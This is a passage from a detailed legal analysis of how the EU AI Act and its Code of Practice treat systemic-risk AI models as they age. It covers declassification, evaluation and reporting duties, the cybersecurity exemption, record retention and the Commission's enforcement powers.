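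The European Commission could avoid this problem by relying less on compute. In its early questions and answers, it mentioned adding other thresholds as well as changing the figure. A delegated act could, for example, raise the compute threshold and add a benchmark score that brings efficient new models back in. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has done some of the preparation. It set up a pool of experts, who worked from September 2024 to June 2025 on methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks (JRC, 2025). One of the six resulting reports is about training compute thresholds.

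### The missing exit

Unless the threshold changes, a provider has no express way to take its model out of the class if it notified the model because of its compute and either made no rebuttal or had its rebuttal rejected. The same applies if the provider failed to notify and the Commission then designated the model under Article 52(1) rather than Article 52(4). This gap probably affects most models in the class.

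Oddly, the provider of a moderately capable model that the Commission designated for its large number of users can ask for a review about every six months, while the provider of a former world leader cannot, even after its model has fallen behind the designated one on every test. Legislators may have wanted a check on the Commission's discretion and thought that providers who notify the Commission had already had their chance to object. That would explain why the first group has a right to review, but not why the second should have none when the facts change later.

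Algolia's *Article 52b*, an unofficial copy of an earlier version of the article, already limits the right to request reassessment to models designated under paragraph 4. This suggests that the limit was not a mistake made in the final editing. The final law also replaces "concrete" reasons with "detailed" ones in the same provision, so somebody reviewed the wording and did not extend the right to other providers. But that review may have been legal editing rather than a reconsideration of the policy, and it does not show that anyone considered models that have fallen behind the frontier.

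The Guidelines are similarly one-sided, describing in some detail how the European Commission would reopen its acceptance of a provider's rebuttal when the facts change, but no matching step for a rejection. A safety regulator may reasonably care more about models it has wrongly released from the systemic-risk class than about those it has wrongly kept there, but the most predictable change in the facts is that newer models will overtake the one whose rebuttal was rejected. The Commission could fill much of this gap without new legislation. It has undertaken to review the Guidelines as practical experience makes this necessary, and it could then explain when it would reopen a rejection or reassess a model that its provider notified without objection.

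The legislators did write an express exit into the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. The Commission designates platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU as "very large", which brings extra duties to manage systemic risks. Under Article 33, it must terminate the designation if a platform stays below that number for an uninterrupted year, and the duties end four months after it notifies the provider. The contrast with the AI Act shows that the legislators knew how to write such a clause, and that even with a simple user count they wanted the Commission to decide rather than have the designation end automatically. It does not prove that they meant overtaken AI models to stay in the class forever. A model's training compute never falls, unlike a platform's user count, and its rank depends on what other companies release. The same clause would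 not have worked for AI models without an agreed way of ranking them, which the AI Act does not yet contain. Most systemic-risk models also enter the class without a designation, so there is no decision to terminate, as there always is for a very large platform.

### What general EU law offers

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to it, normally within two months of being notified. This helps a provider whose rebuttal the Commission wrongly rejected. But the courts judge a decision on the facts at the time it was made, so a decision that was correct in 2026 does not become unlawful because another company releases a better model in 2027.

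A request that the Commission revisit its decision is more promising. The EU courts accept that substantial new facts can oblige an institution to re-examine a decision that has become final, and the company can then challenge the outcome. A provider that lost its rebuttal could argue that its model's fall in the rankings is such a fact, since the Commission based its rejection on the model's position at notification. The Commission might reply that the Act lets a provider present its arguments only with the notification. That reply would be weaker if the Commission had already reopened acceptances because of new facts, since it would then have to explain why new facts can reopen an acceptance but not a rejection.

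A provider that never filed a rebuttal is in a worse position, because the Commission has no decision to revisit. The provider can still write to ask whether its model remains in the class, and the right to good administration entitles it to a reply. But if the Commission only answered that the law continues to apply, the courts might treat the reply as an opinion without legal effects, which a company cannot challenge. A provider that expects its model to fall behind the frontier might therefore do better to file a rebuttal and lose, because it could later ask the Commission to revisit that decision. That would be a poor reason to file a weak rebuttal, but the procedure gives providers some incentive to do so.

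If the Commission does not reply, the provider can bring an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty. It must first call on the Commission to act, and it can go to court if the Commission has not defined its position within two months. The action works only where the institution has a duty to act, and the Commission "may" reassess designated models but has no express duty to reassess notified ones. A refusal also ends the failure to act, so the action can force the Commission to answer but not to remove the model from the systemic-risk class.

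A provider could not easily force the Commission to raise the threshold, because a company cannot normally use an action for failure to act to demand general legislation. A member state could try. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. But the law in that case set a deadline, while Article 51(3) only requires the Commission to act "when necessary". A government would have to show that the 10^25 figure was so outdated that the Commission had no choice but to raise it.

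A provider would probably raise the matter informally before going to court. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient. A provider could use these dialogues to ask whether the AI Office still expects full compliance for an overtaken model. A favourable answer would make enforcement less likely, and a precise written assurance might also help in a dispute over a fine, but neither would take the model out of the class.

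### Re-entry through Annex XIII

A model that has left the class can return to it. The European Commission states that it can still designate a model under Annex XIII after accepting a rebuttal, and nothing in Article 52 would prevent it from doing so after a change in the threshold either. Designation requires equivalent capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to them. Impact matters for overtaken models because they may have far more users than newer, better ones.

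Annex XIII makes this easier to establish by presuming a high impact on the internal market once a model has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular model could easily pass that figure while falling behind on every benchmark. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion. In its early questions and answers, the European Commission gave reach, scalability and scaffolding as reasons why a model below the state of the art might still pose systemic risks. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it, for instance, use tools and work through a task in steps. Better scaffolding can make an old model more useful without further training.

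Systemic risk is by definition "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A court would probably still reject a provider's argument that user numbers alone therefore cannot create it, because that reading would give the words "or an impact" almost no effect. The presumption in Annex XIII concerns only one criterion. The Commission still has to conclude that the model's impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models, and many products with 10,000 business customers pose no danger to society as a whole.

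When a model re-enters the class by designation, the provider's duties begin again only once the Commission informs it of the designation. Six months later, the provider can ask for a reassessment, an advantage it did not have while the model was in the class because of its compute. The Commission could also designate an overtaken model without waiting for it to leave the class, so that the model's place there would no longer depend on whether its original status had lapsed.

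### The position in late 2026

The Commission has been able to accept or reject rebuttals and designate models since 2 August 2025, but its public pages show no sign that any model has left the class. In late November 2026, its page on Article 51 still gave 10^25 FLOP as the threshold and mentioned no delegated act. A month earlier, its page on Article 52, which requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, linked to the Guidelines but not to a list.

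*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission's press release on the start of enforcement in August, does not mention a list of models either, or any designation or accepted rebuttal. It does announce a list of more than 180 signatories to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. It also reports that the 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting. Designations prompted by the panel's alerts could therefore hardly have begun before the summer of 2026, although the Commission could have designated models on its own initiative.

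The Commission may have made decisions that it has not published. Confidentiality may limit what it publishes, and neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines require it to announce each accepted rebuttal. It also does much of its supervision in private. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about model safety and security and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the companies that received these safety requests, though Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Without a published list, a business that builds on an older model has to ask the provider whether the model is still in the class, and the provider may not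 be certain.

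## How do the duties change as a model that is still classified grows old?

Article 55 has no lighter regime for old models. As long as a model stays in the systemic-risk class, its provider has the same four duties in the third year of sale as on the day of release. The work each duty requires can shrink, though, because the Act requires only "adequate" cybersecurity and the Commission wants risk measures to be proportionate. Neither the Act nor the Commission sets a schedule for this, so most of the detail comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments on safety and security. Several of these relax once a model falls behind either models that the signatory knows well, usually its own, or models that anyone can download. A model's distance from the world's most advanced models, which matters for classification,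 does not by itself relax any of the commitments.

The Commission does not appear to have amended this chapter of the Code in 2026. In September, its page on the Code offered the same three chapters for download, and its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, describes Commitment 8 with the same three measures as the 2025 text. A proposal on artificialintelligenceact.eu recommends reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. Meanwhile, signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to discuss how to apply the text.

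### Evaluation and the Model Report

Article 55(1)(a) does not specify how often providers must evaluate their models. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories test a model in two ways. One is through lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated test runs, at "trigger points" throughout the model's lifecycle. The signatory sets and justifies these points in its Safety and Security Framework, the company-wide document on how it manages systemic risk. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a wider group of users, more computation per answer or access to new tools.

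The full process takes much more work. The signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one with state-of-the-art evaluations and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do all this before release and again after certain later events, though it can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

Trigger points based on compute or development stages stop occurring once a model is no longer in training. A signatory that had chosen only those would in effect stop running the lighter tests on its old models, which is hard to reconcile with a commitment to assess risks continuously along the entire lifecycle. Each signatory therefore probably needs at least one trigger point based on time or use. Signatories must also review the Framework at least every 12 months, including whether its processes suit the models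 they already have on the market.

The results go into the Model Report, in which the signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report at least every six months if the model is "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". The word "respective" means that each signatory compares the model only with its own other models. A company whose best model is a year behind its rivals must therefore still update that model's report every six months. A company that has just replaced a leading model with a much better one may no longer have to do so for the old model, even if it outperforms everything the first company sells. This test makes little sense as a measure of danger, but a company can apply it without testing anyone else's models.

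Even a signatory's top models are exempt from the six-monthly update in three situations:

- the model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed since the last report;
- the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk that the signatory has identified, a status explained below.

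The first exception probably matters most for old models, since many companies stop changing a model once they move on to its successor. The schedule therefore mainly affects models that are still changing. Some leading models may never reach their first scheduled update because a successor replaces them first. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, although a company with two such similar models might well have to count both "amongst" its most capable.

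Other updates have nothing to do with the model's rank. A signatory must update the report at any age if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

- a condition has come about that the signatory had itself named as one that would defeat its reasoning;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer;
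- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- evaluation methods have improved materially, or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

Some of these can happen to a model that its provider has not changed for a year. A tester in 2027 with better software around the model may get it to do things that the testers in 2025 missed. The Code also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and those people keep improving. So as a model ages, there are reasons to test it again as well as reasons to worry less about it.

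Better tests do not always require the signatory to update an old report, however. If it originally found its model far below any dangerous level, a somewhat better method may not change the conclusion. An update means repeating the full process, except for the parts that are still appropriate. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most types of evaluation, so updating an old model's report can occupy a specialist team for a month. The signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish, unless it is deliberately changing the model, in which case it must complete the update before releasing the change.

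The Code also does not relax the duty to assess and mitigate risks under Article 55(1)(b) as a model ages. Signatories may keep a model on the market only while they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise have to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it. The safeguards must also withstand deliberate attacks. If users discover a new way to get around an old model's refusals, it is not enough that the safeguards were adequate at release.

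Measure 3.5 adds post-market monitoring from the model's release until the signatory stops offering the model. Suitable methods include user feedback, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report faults), searches of public forums for patterns of misuse, and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. The signatory must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

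The AI Office discussed this measure with signatories on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that they considered how information on real-world use "could support" monitoring and risk assessment. The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* goes further, concluding that companies that test only once no longer meet the Commission's expectations. The Code already required monitoring after release, so the meeting probably changed less than the article suggests. But it does show that the AI Office is interested in how people use a model, and there is a lot of this information for a popular old model.

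### Comparison with a safe reference model

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, some of the more expensive duties do not apply if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The signatory makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so an old model may meet the test for one risk but not another. Every signatory has to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

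To serve as a safe reference, a model must normally have been through the full process with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. The signatory must also know the model well, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a signatory is presumed to know the models it developed itself this well. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

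The model that the signatory wants to compare must then pass three tests:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, which must be at least state of the art. The signatory may disregard negligible measurement error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the two models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

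When a company releases a successor and completes the full process for it, the older model will usually pass the benchmark test but may still fail the third test. For example, the company may accept the newer model's biological risks only because strong filters block questions about dangerous pathogens. If the older model has weaker filters, its lower benchmark scores are not enough. The company would have to improve those filters or show that the older model's more limited knowledge makes stronger ones unnecessary.

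A competitor's closed model can rarely serve as the reference, because the signatory would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters. A company can therefore reduce its duties for an old model by developing a more capable one itself, but usually not by citing another company's more capable model.

Models that went on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025 can serve as references without having completed the full process. The Code gives no reason for this. The most likely reason is that no model had completed the process by then, so signatories would otherwise have had nothing to compare their models with. The older models had also been in use for months or years, so people had had some chance to notice serious problems.

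The rule is still generous, because a lack of known problems is weaker evidence than a full assessment, especially for rare harms such as an attack with a biological weapon. Its cut-off date is also earlier than the Act's, so a model released between 10 July and 2 August 2025 is a legacy model under the Act but must complete the full process before it can serve as a reference.

A signatory with a similarly safe or safer model does not have to use independent external evaluators for the risk in question, offer outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also stop the six-monthly updates. It still has to run its own evaluations, monitor the model, maintain safeguards and report incidents, and it must justify the comparison in the Model Report.

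This relief can end if the reference model loses its status, for example because an incident shows that it was more dangerous than the signatory thought. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model. If it doesn't, it must carry out everything it had skipped for the old model.

Companies sometimes use a looser comparison, known as a "marginal risk" clause, to release a riskier model because competitors already offer similarly unsafe ones. Rivals' newer models may well be more dangerous than an overtaken model, but Appendix 2 requires a reference model with acceptable risks, so the overtaken model's provider cannot use a dangerous one for comparison. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office also made clear at the July meeting that companies may rely on marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

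### Cybersecurity

The Code's only complete exemption for a model that has fallen behind is in Commitment 6, on cybersecurity. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters are publicly available for download. The reasoning seems to be that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free, though free alternatives may not remove the danger. Without this exemption, the signatory must protect the model until it publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, even if it has taken the model off the market.

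Without the exemption, signatories have to decide which attackers to protect the model against. These must include at least criminal groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Signatories must also keep a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, encrypt the parameters, limit who can access them, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and have specialists try to break in.

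Open-weight models lag by about four months on average in Epoch AI's data, which gives a first estimate of how soon the exemption could apply. An estimate based on the 8-point gap in scores and the index's recent pace is closer to seven months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, based on two models. A closed model that leads the world on release might therefore qualify for the exemption about four to seven months later. A weaker one could qualify sooner, possibly on the day of its release.

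This estimate is rough because the open-weight model has to be better, not merely equal, and measurements are often too imprecise to show that. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. The Code also does not specify whether an open model must be better at everything or only overall. An old closed model might be worse than an open one at mathematics but better at finding software vulnerabilities, which would give someone a reason to steal it. Given the purpose of the commitment, a careful provider would compare the capabilities that could cause serious harm and ignore the overall score.

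The glossary could delay the exemption much further. It defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model *with systemic risk*, so a downloadable model counts only if it is also classified as having systemic risk. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 outscores Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index. But its estimated training compute is below the threshold, so the Commission does not treat it as a systemic-risk model unless it has designated it as one. Without that designation, on the literal wording, Kimi K2.5 would not exempt Anthropic from protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

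The rest of the glossary supports the literal reading. Samwald and colleagues define a "similar model" as one "with or without systemic risk", and use "AI model" to include models outside the class. Commitment 6 contains neither expression. The purpose of the exemption counts against this reading, because the amount of compute used to train a free alternative makes no difference to a thief.

The European Commission's report on Commitment 8 interprets the Code by its wording, context and purpose, and considers proportionality. If the AI Office used the same method for Commitment 6, it could reasonably accept a model like Kimi K2.5 as the comparison. Until it does, a provider is safer following the literal reading.

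The exemption may help a large developer less than it seems to, because such a company often keeps old and new models on the same infrastructure and has to protect the new ones anyway. A smaller company with a single ageing flagship model would benefit more.

A more serious objection is that the exemption removes the Code's whole security commitment, which covers sabotage as well as theft. An attacker could still alter or sabotage the model a company's customers are using, even if a better free model exists elsewhere. This makes the exemption difficult to justify for an old model that is still widely used.

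### Incident reporting

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 turns this into fixed deadlines for signatories. They run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and they apply even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The initial report is due within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
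- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

While the incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

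None of these deadlines depends on the model's age or rank, and a "similarly safe or safer" model gets no extra time. Under the Code, more severe incidents require more detailed reports and more resources for reporting, and the resources required also depend on how far the model was involved. If an old model is exempt from the cybersecurity requirements of Commitment 6 and is stolen in a serious breach, the company must still report the breach within five days.

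Incidents involving an old model are harder to notice. Other companies may have built the model into hundreds of products, and the provider may hear about a problem late or not at all. The deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a provider that hardly monitors its old models would have fewer deadlines to meet. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report problems.

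The Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several recent incidents, according to a press report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. A provider that had tracked incidents only for its newest model would struggle to say how many there had been.

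### Do these reductions hold up under the Act?

Article 55(1)(d) of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for every systemic-risk model. Only the Code exempts models that are less capable than a freely downloadable one, and Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

In practice, a signatory that properly applies the exemption is fairly safe from enforcement by the Commission. The Commission encourages companies to sign the Code by promising less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods offer, so it could hardly fine a signatory for following the text. The Court of Justice is not bound by the Code, however, and could hold that "adequate" protection still means some protection. A signatory would be wise to keep at least basic safeguards against tampering.

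A company that has not signed the Code cannot invoke the exemption directly. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, according to *AI Act*, an introduction to the Code by the law firm UGGC Avocats. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that by January 2026 Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. Non-signatories can prove compliance in other ways, but the Commission has announced stricter controls for them, according to UGGC Avocats.

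The best argument for a non-signatory rests on the word "adequate". The Act allows systemic-risk models to be open-source, and it cannot sensibly require a company to keep parameters secret after publishing them. What counts as adequate must therefore depend on the circumstances, including what an attacker could gain. Recital 115 also limits protection over the whole lifecycle to cases where it is appropriate. Since the Act's wording is the same for everyone, the non-signatory could cite Commitment 6 as evidence of what experts consider reasonable.

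This argument supports lighter protection for an overtaken model better than it supports none. A closed model can still be stolen or altered, whereas published parameters can no longer be protected. The Commission could also object that the company is picking the most convenient sentence from a code it otherwise rejects. Signatories that use the exemption must still send the AI Office a Model Report and keep it up to date. A non-signatory would do better to write its own assessment of who might attack the old model, what they would gain, and which protections the company is therefore keeping.

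Non-signatories can choose their own timetable for evaluations, because Article 55 does not mention Model Reports or six-monthly updates. But they also have no list of events that settles when an old assessment is out of date. Mondaq explains that Article 91 lets the Commission demand any documents it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission's first requests also covered independent external evaluations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August 2026 rather than 29 August. A provider with no test results from after the model's release would struggle to show that it had assessed the risks continuously.

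Signatories also make most of these judgments themselves. They choose the trigger points, decide which of their models are the most capable and select the benchmarks for comparing an old model with a reference. They must justify their choice of benchmarks in the Model Report, but Commitment 6 does not expressly require them to tell the AI Office that they are using its exemption. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, criticizes the fact that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and calls for the EU to be able to verify them.

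Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, likewise argues that providers do not have to disclose, as separate decisions, when they stop testing or what they count as a conclusive evaluation. Both criticisms concern frontier models, but they may apply even more to old ones, because fewer outsiders are still testing them.

The table lists what can reduce each duty while a model is still classified. The sources are provisions of the Code unless the table names the Act.

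| Duty | What reduces it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-touch evaluations | Nothing tied to age, but the signatory sets the trigger points | Measures 1.1 and 1.2 |
| Full assessment after a material change or incident | Nothing tied to age, but earlier work that is still appropriate need not be repeated | Measures 1.2 and 7.6 |
| Six-monthly Model Report update | The model is no longer among the signatory's most capable on the market, has not changed, will have a more capable successor within a month, or is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk | Measure 7.6 |
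| Independent external evaluation | The model is similarly safe or safer for the risk in question, or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search | Appendix 3.5 |
| Post-market monitoring | Nothing while the model is on the market, except that a similarly safe or safer model needs no free access for outside evaluators | Measure 3.5 |
| Published summary of the Model Report | The model is similarly safe or safer, or publication is not necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | Measure 10.2 |
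| Safety mitigations | Nothing tied to age | Commitment 5 |
| Cybersecurity | A better model is available for download, or the signatory has published or securely deleted the parameters | Commitment 6; no equivalent in Article 55(1)(d) of the Act |
| Serious-incident reporting | Nothing tied to age | Measure 9.3; Article 55(1)(c) of the Act |

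## What remains once a model is declassified or withdrawn?

People may describe three different events as the end of a model, and different duties remain after each. A decision can take a model out of the systemic-risk class while its provider goes on selling it. A provider can stop offering a model that is still in the class. A provider that has published a model's parameters can also take down the download page, but it cannot recall the copies that other people have made.

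### The model leaves the class but stays on sale

The provider no longer has the four extra duties of Article 55, but it keeps the Article 53 duties of any other provider of a general-purpose model. These include cooperating with the Commission and national authorities under Article 53(3) (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A company that sells a closed model needs almost the same documentation as before, but it can leave out the detailed account of evaluation strategies and adversarial testing that Annex XI requires for systemic-risk models.

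Open-source providers gain more because they can regain their exemption from both documentation duties. If they are based outside the EU, Article 54(6) then also exempts them from appointing an authorised representative there.

Many downloadable models would still not qualify for the open-source exemption. The European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. Licences that allow only research, or that require a separate agreement above a certain number of monthly users, do not meet this requirement. The provider may charge for optional support, and the licence may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate. The provider must also publish the model's architecture and explain its capabilities and limitations. A company whose licence is too restrictive could relax it once the model is no longer classified as posing systemic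 risk, but it would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

It is less clear whether a provider must report an incident it discovers after declassification. Suppose a decision removes a model from the class on 1 June, and in August the provider learns that the model contributed to a death in April. If the duties stop when the Commission informs the provider, as they do after an accepted rebuttal, the provider had no reporting duty by the time it learned of the death. If it had known in April, it would have had ten days to report under the Code, and the later declassification would not excuse a missed deadline.

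In August, no provision clearly requires the provider to report the incident. One could argue that the duty attaches to the incident, which happened while the model was in the class, but a provider cannot report what it does not know. Reporting anyway seems sensible, since the Commission could ask for the same information. Signatories of the Code also recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Samwald and colleagues put it.

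### The provider stops offering the model

A withdrawn model is still classified as having systemic risk, because its capabilities and training compute stay the same. Only post-market monitoring and the six-monthly updates of the Model Report end, because they depend on the model being on the market.

Other duties continue if anyone still uses the model, because the Commission counts use as part of the lifecycle. Samwald and colleagues define use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". Signatories may also continue using a model only while they judge its risks acceptable. A company therefore still has to assess and mitigate a model's risks if it closes public access but keeps running the model internally, for example to produce training data for its successor.

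Recital 97 supports this reading. According to the European Commission's early questions and answers, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. Systemic-risk models do not qualify for the exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for serving customers and do not affect anyone's rights. The recital only addresses how a model's time on the market begins. Still, if purely internal use is enough to trigger the duties for these models, it would be odd if the same use could not keep those duties in force.

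Customers may also have copies on their own servers. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as returning or disabling what customers already have. If a provider only withdraws its model, those copies remain in use, so on the Commission's reading the model's lifecycle continues.

A provider may learn of an old incident after people have stopped using the model. Commitment 9 covers "serious incidents along the entire model lifecycle". This could mean that the provider reports incidents only until the lifecycle ends, or that it reports every incident from that period, even if it learns of one later. The second reading fits the Act better, because Article 55(1)(c) does not require the model to be on the market and the model is still in the systemic-risk class. Reporting old incidents is also useful because a serious incident with one model can oblige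 a signatory to update its reports on similar models, including the successor.

Such discoveries are less likely once post-market monitoring ends, but the Code's separate duty to look out for incidents remains. Closing the reporting channel on the day of withdrawal would therefore be a mistake.

A retired model can also be stolen. A provider that leaves old parameters on a server would have to report their theft, even years after the last customer left. Securely deleting them removes this risk but also prevents anyone from testing the model again. Neither the Act nor the Code expressly requires a provider to keep a retired model's parameters, but deleting them after the Commission has asked for access would be much riskier, because failure to provide access is itself punishable.

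### The parameters are public

Once a model's parameters are public, its provider cannot tell when the last person stops using it, so its lifecycle may have no identifiable end under the Commission's definition. Taking down the download page changes very little. Declassification is the only clear way to end the extra duties for such a model, whereas the provider of a closed model can end most of the work by withdrawing it and deleting the parameters.

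The provider can still evaluate the model, since it has the same parameters as everyone else, and keep the documentation up to date. It can also report incidents, although it has no records of what people do with the model on their own computers. Some of the Code's monitoring methods, such as searching public forums, do not require such records.

The provider can do much less to mitigate risks. It cannot filter the inputs and outputs of other people's copies, retrain those copies or cut off a dangerous user. It can still release a safer version, offer tools that help others reduce the risks, publish warnings and change the licence for future downloads. The Code's security commitment no longer applies.

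A court would probably not fine a provider for failing to recall copies it cannot reach, but it might well fine the provider for how it published them. The Code requires signatories to use safeguards that suit the model's "release and distribution strategy" and to allow a safety margin for people circumventing or disabling those safeguards. If anyone could easily remove the safeguards from a dangerous model, the provider may have broken its duties on the day of release.

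Companies that modify a declassified or withdrawn model may also acquire duties. The European Commission treats a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original "has been classified" as systemic-risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The Guidelines do not specify whether this applies when the original has since been declassified. Even if it does not, declassification may not help a company that modifies the model this heavily, because the Commission also counts the compute used to train the original's parameters. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modified version would already exceed the threshold, and the company would have to notify the Commission and make its own case for any exemption.

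### How long must the records last?

Under Measure 9.4 of the Code, signatories keep information on serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. Under Measure 10.1, they keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and of how it is built into AI systems, for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. The Code's Transparency chapter sets the same ten-year period for earlier versions of the general model documentation.

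Article 53 contains no retention period, so an EU company that has not signed the Code has no fixed end date for keeping its documentation. For companies outside the EU, the Act sets a period for the authorised representative. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, the representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model was placed on the market. A non-EU company therefore still needs a representative to do this after it has withdrawn the model.

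The following example shows how the periods combine. A signatory places a closed systemic-risk model on the EU market on 1 March 2026. On 10 June 2027 the model contributes to a death. The company learns of it the same day, so its initial report is due by 20 June. It resolves the incident on 1 September and files the final report on 31 October 2027, the last permitted day. It withdraws the model on 1 March 2028 but keeps the parameters in storage. The model is never declassified. The last row of the table assumes that the company also neglected post-market monitoring until the withdrawal.

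| What the company owes or risks | June 2030 | June 2033 | June 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the 2027 incident | Must keep them | May delete them, since the last period ended on 31 October 2032 | May delete them |
| Model documentation | Must keep it | Must keep it until 1 March 2036 | May delete it |
| Protection of the stored parameters | Required, unless a better downloadable model exempts it | The same | The same |
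| Reports of newly discovered incidents | Probably required | Probably required | Probably required |
| Fine for the neglected monitoring | Possible | Possible only if the Commission restarted the time limit before 1 March 2033 | Possible only if the time limit is still running after a restart, and normally not after 1 March 2038 |

If the company discovered another incident in November 2029, records from that month would have their own five-year period, ending in November 2034. If it deleted the parameters in 2028, it would no longer have to protect them. Destroying the model documentation in 2036 during an investigation would be unwise, because the Commission might have two more years to impose a fine.

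### Which powers does the Commission keep?

Most of the Commission's investigation and enforcement powers cover all general-purpose models, so declassification removes only some of them. None of the provisions requires the model to be on sale when the Commission acts.

| Power | Available for any general-purpose model | Depends on systemic-risk status |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Documentation drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and other information needed to assess compliance | Nothing |
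| Evaluations (Article 92) | Evaluations to check compliance, if the information already gathered is insufficient | Investigations of systemic risks at Union level |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Compliance with Articles 53 and 54; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Binding commitments, and in practice probably risk mitigation |
| Fines (Article 101) | Infringements, and failure to comply with the requests above | Nothing, although Article 55 itself can be infringed only for a systemic-risk model |

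The European Commission's *Article 91* page refers to documentation "drawn up" by the provider. The Commission can therefore ask in 2030 for documentation of a model's 2026 safety tests, even if the model was declassified in between.

Evaluations are more restricted. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office could test a former systemic-risk model to check whether its provider had met its duties while they applied. The Commission would have to designate the model again before the AI Office could test it solely to investigate its present systemic risks. When the Commission evaluates a model, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules on evaluations and fines, allows it to request the parameters and every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

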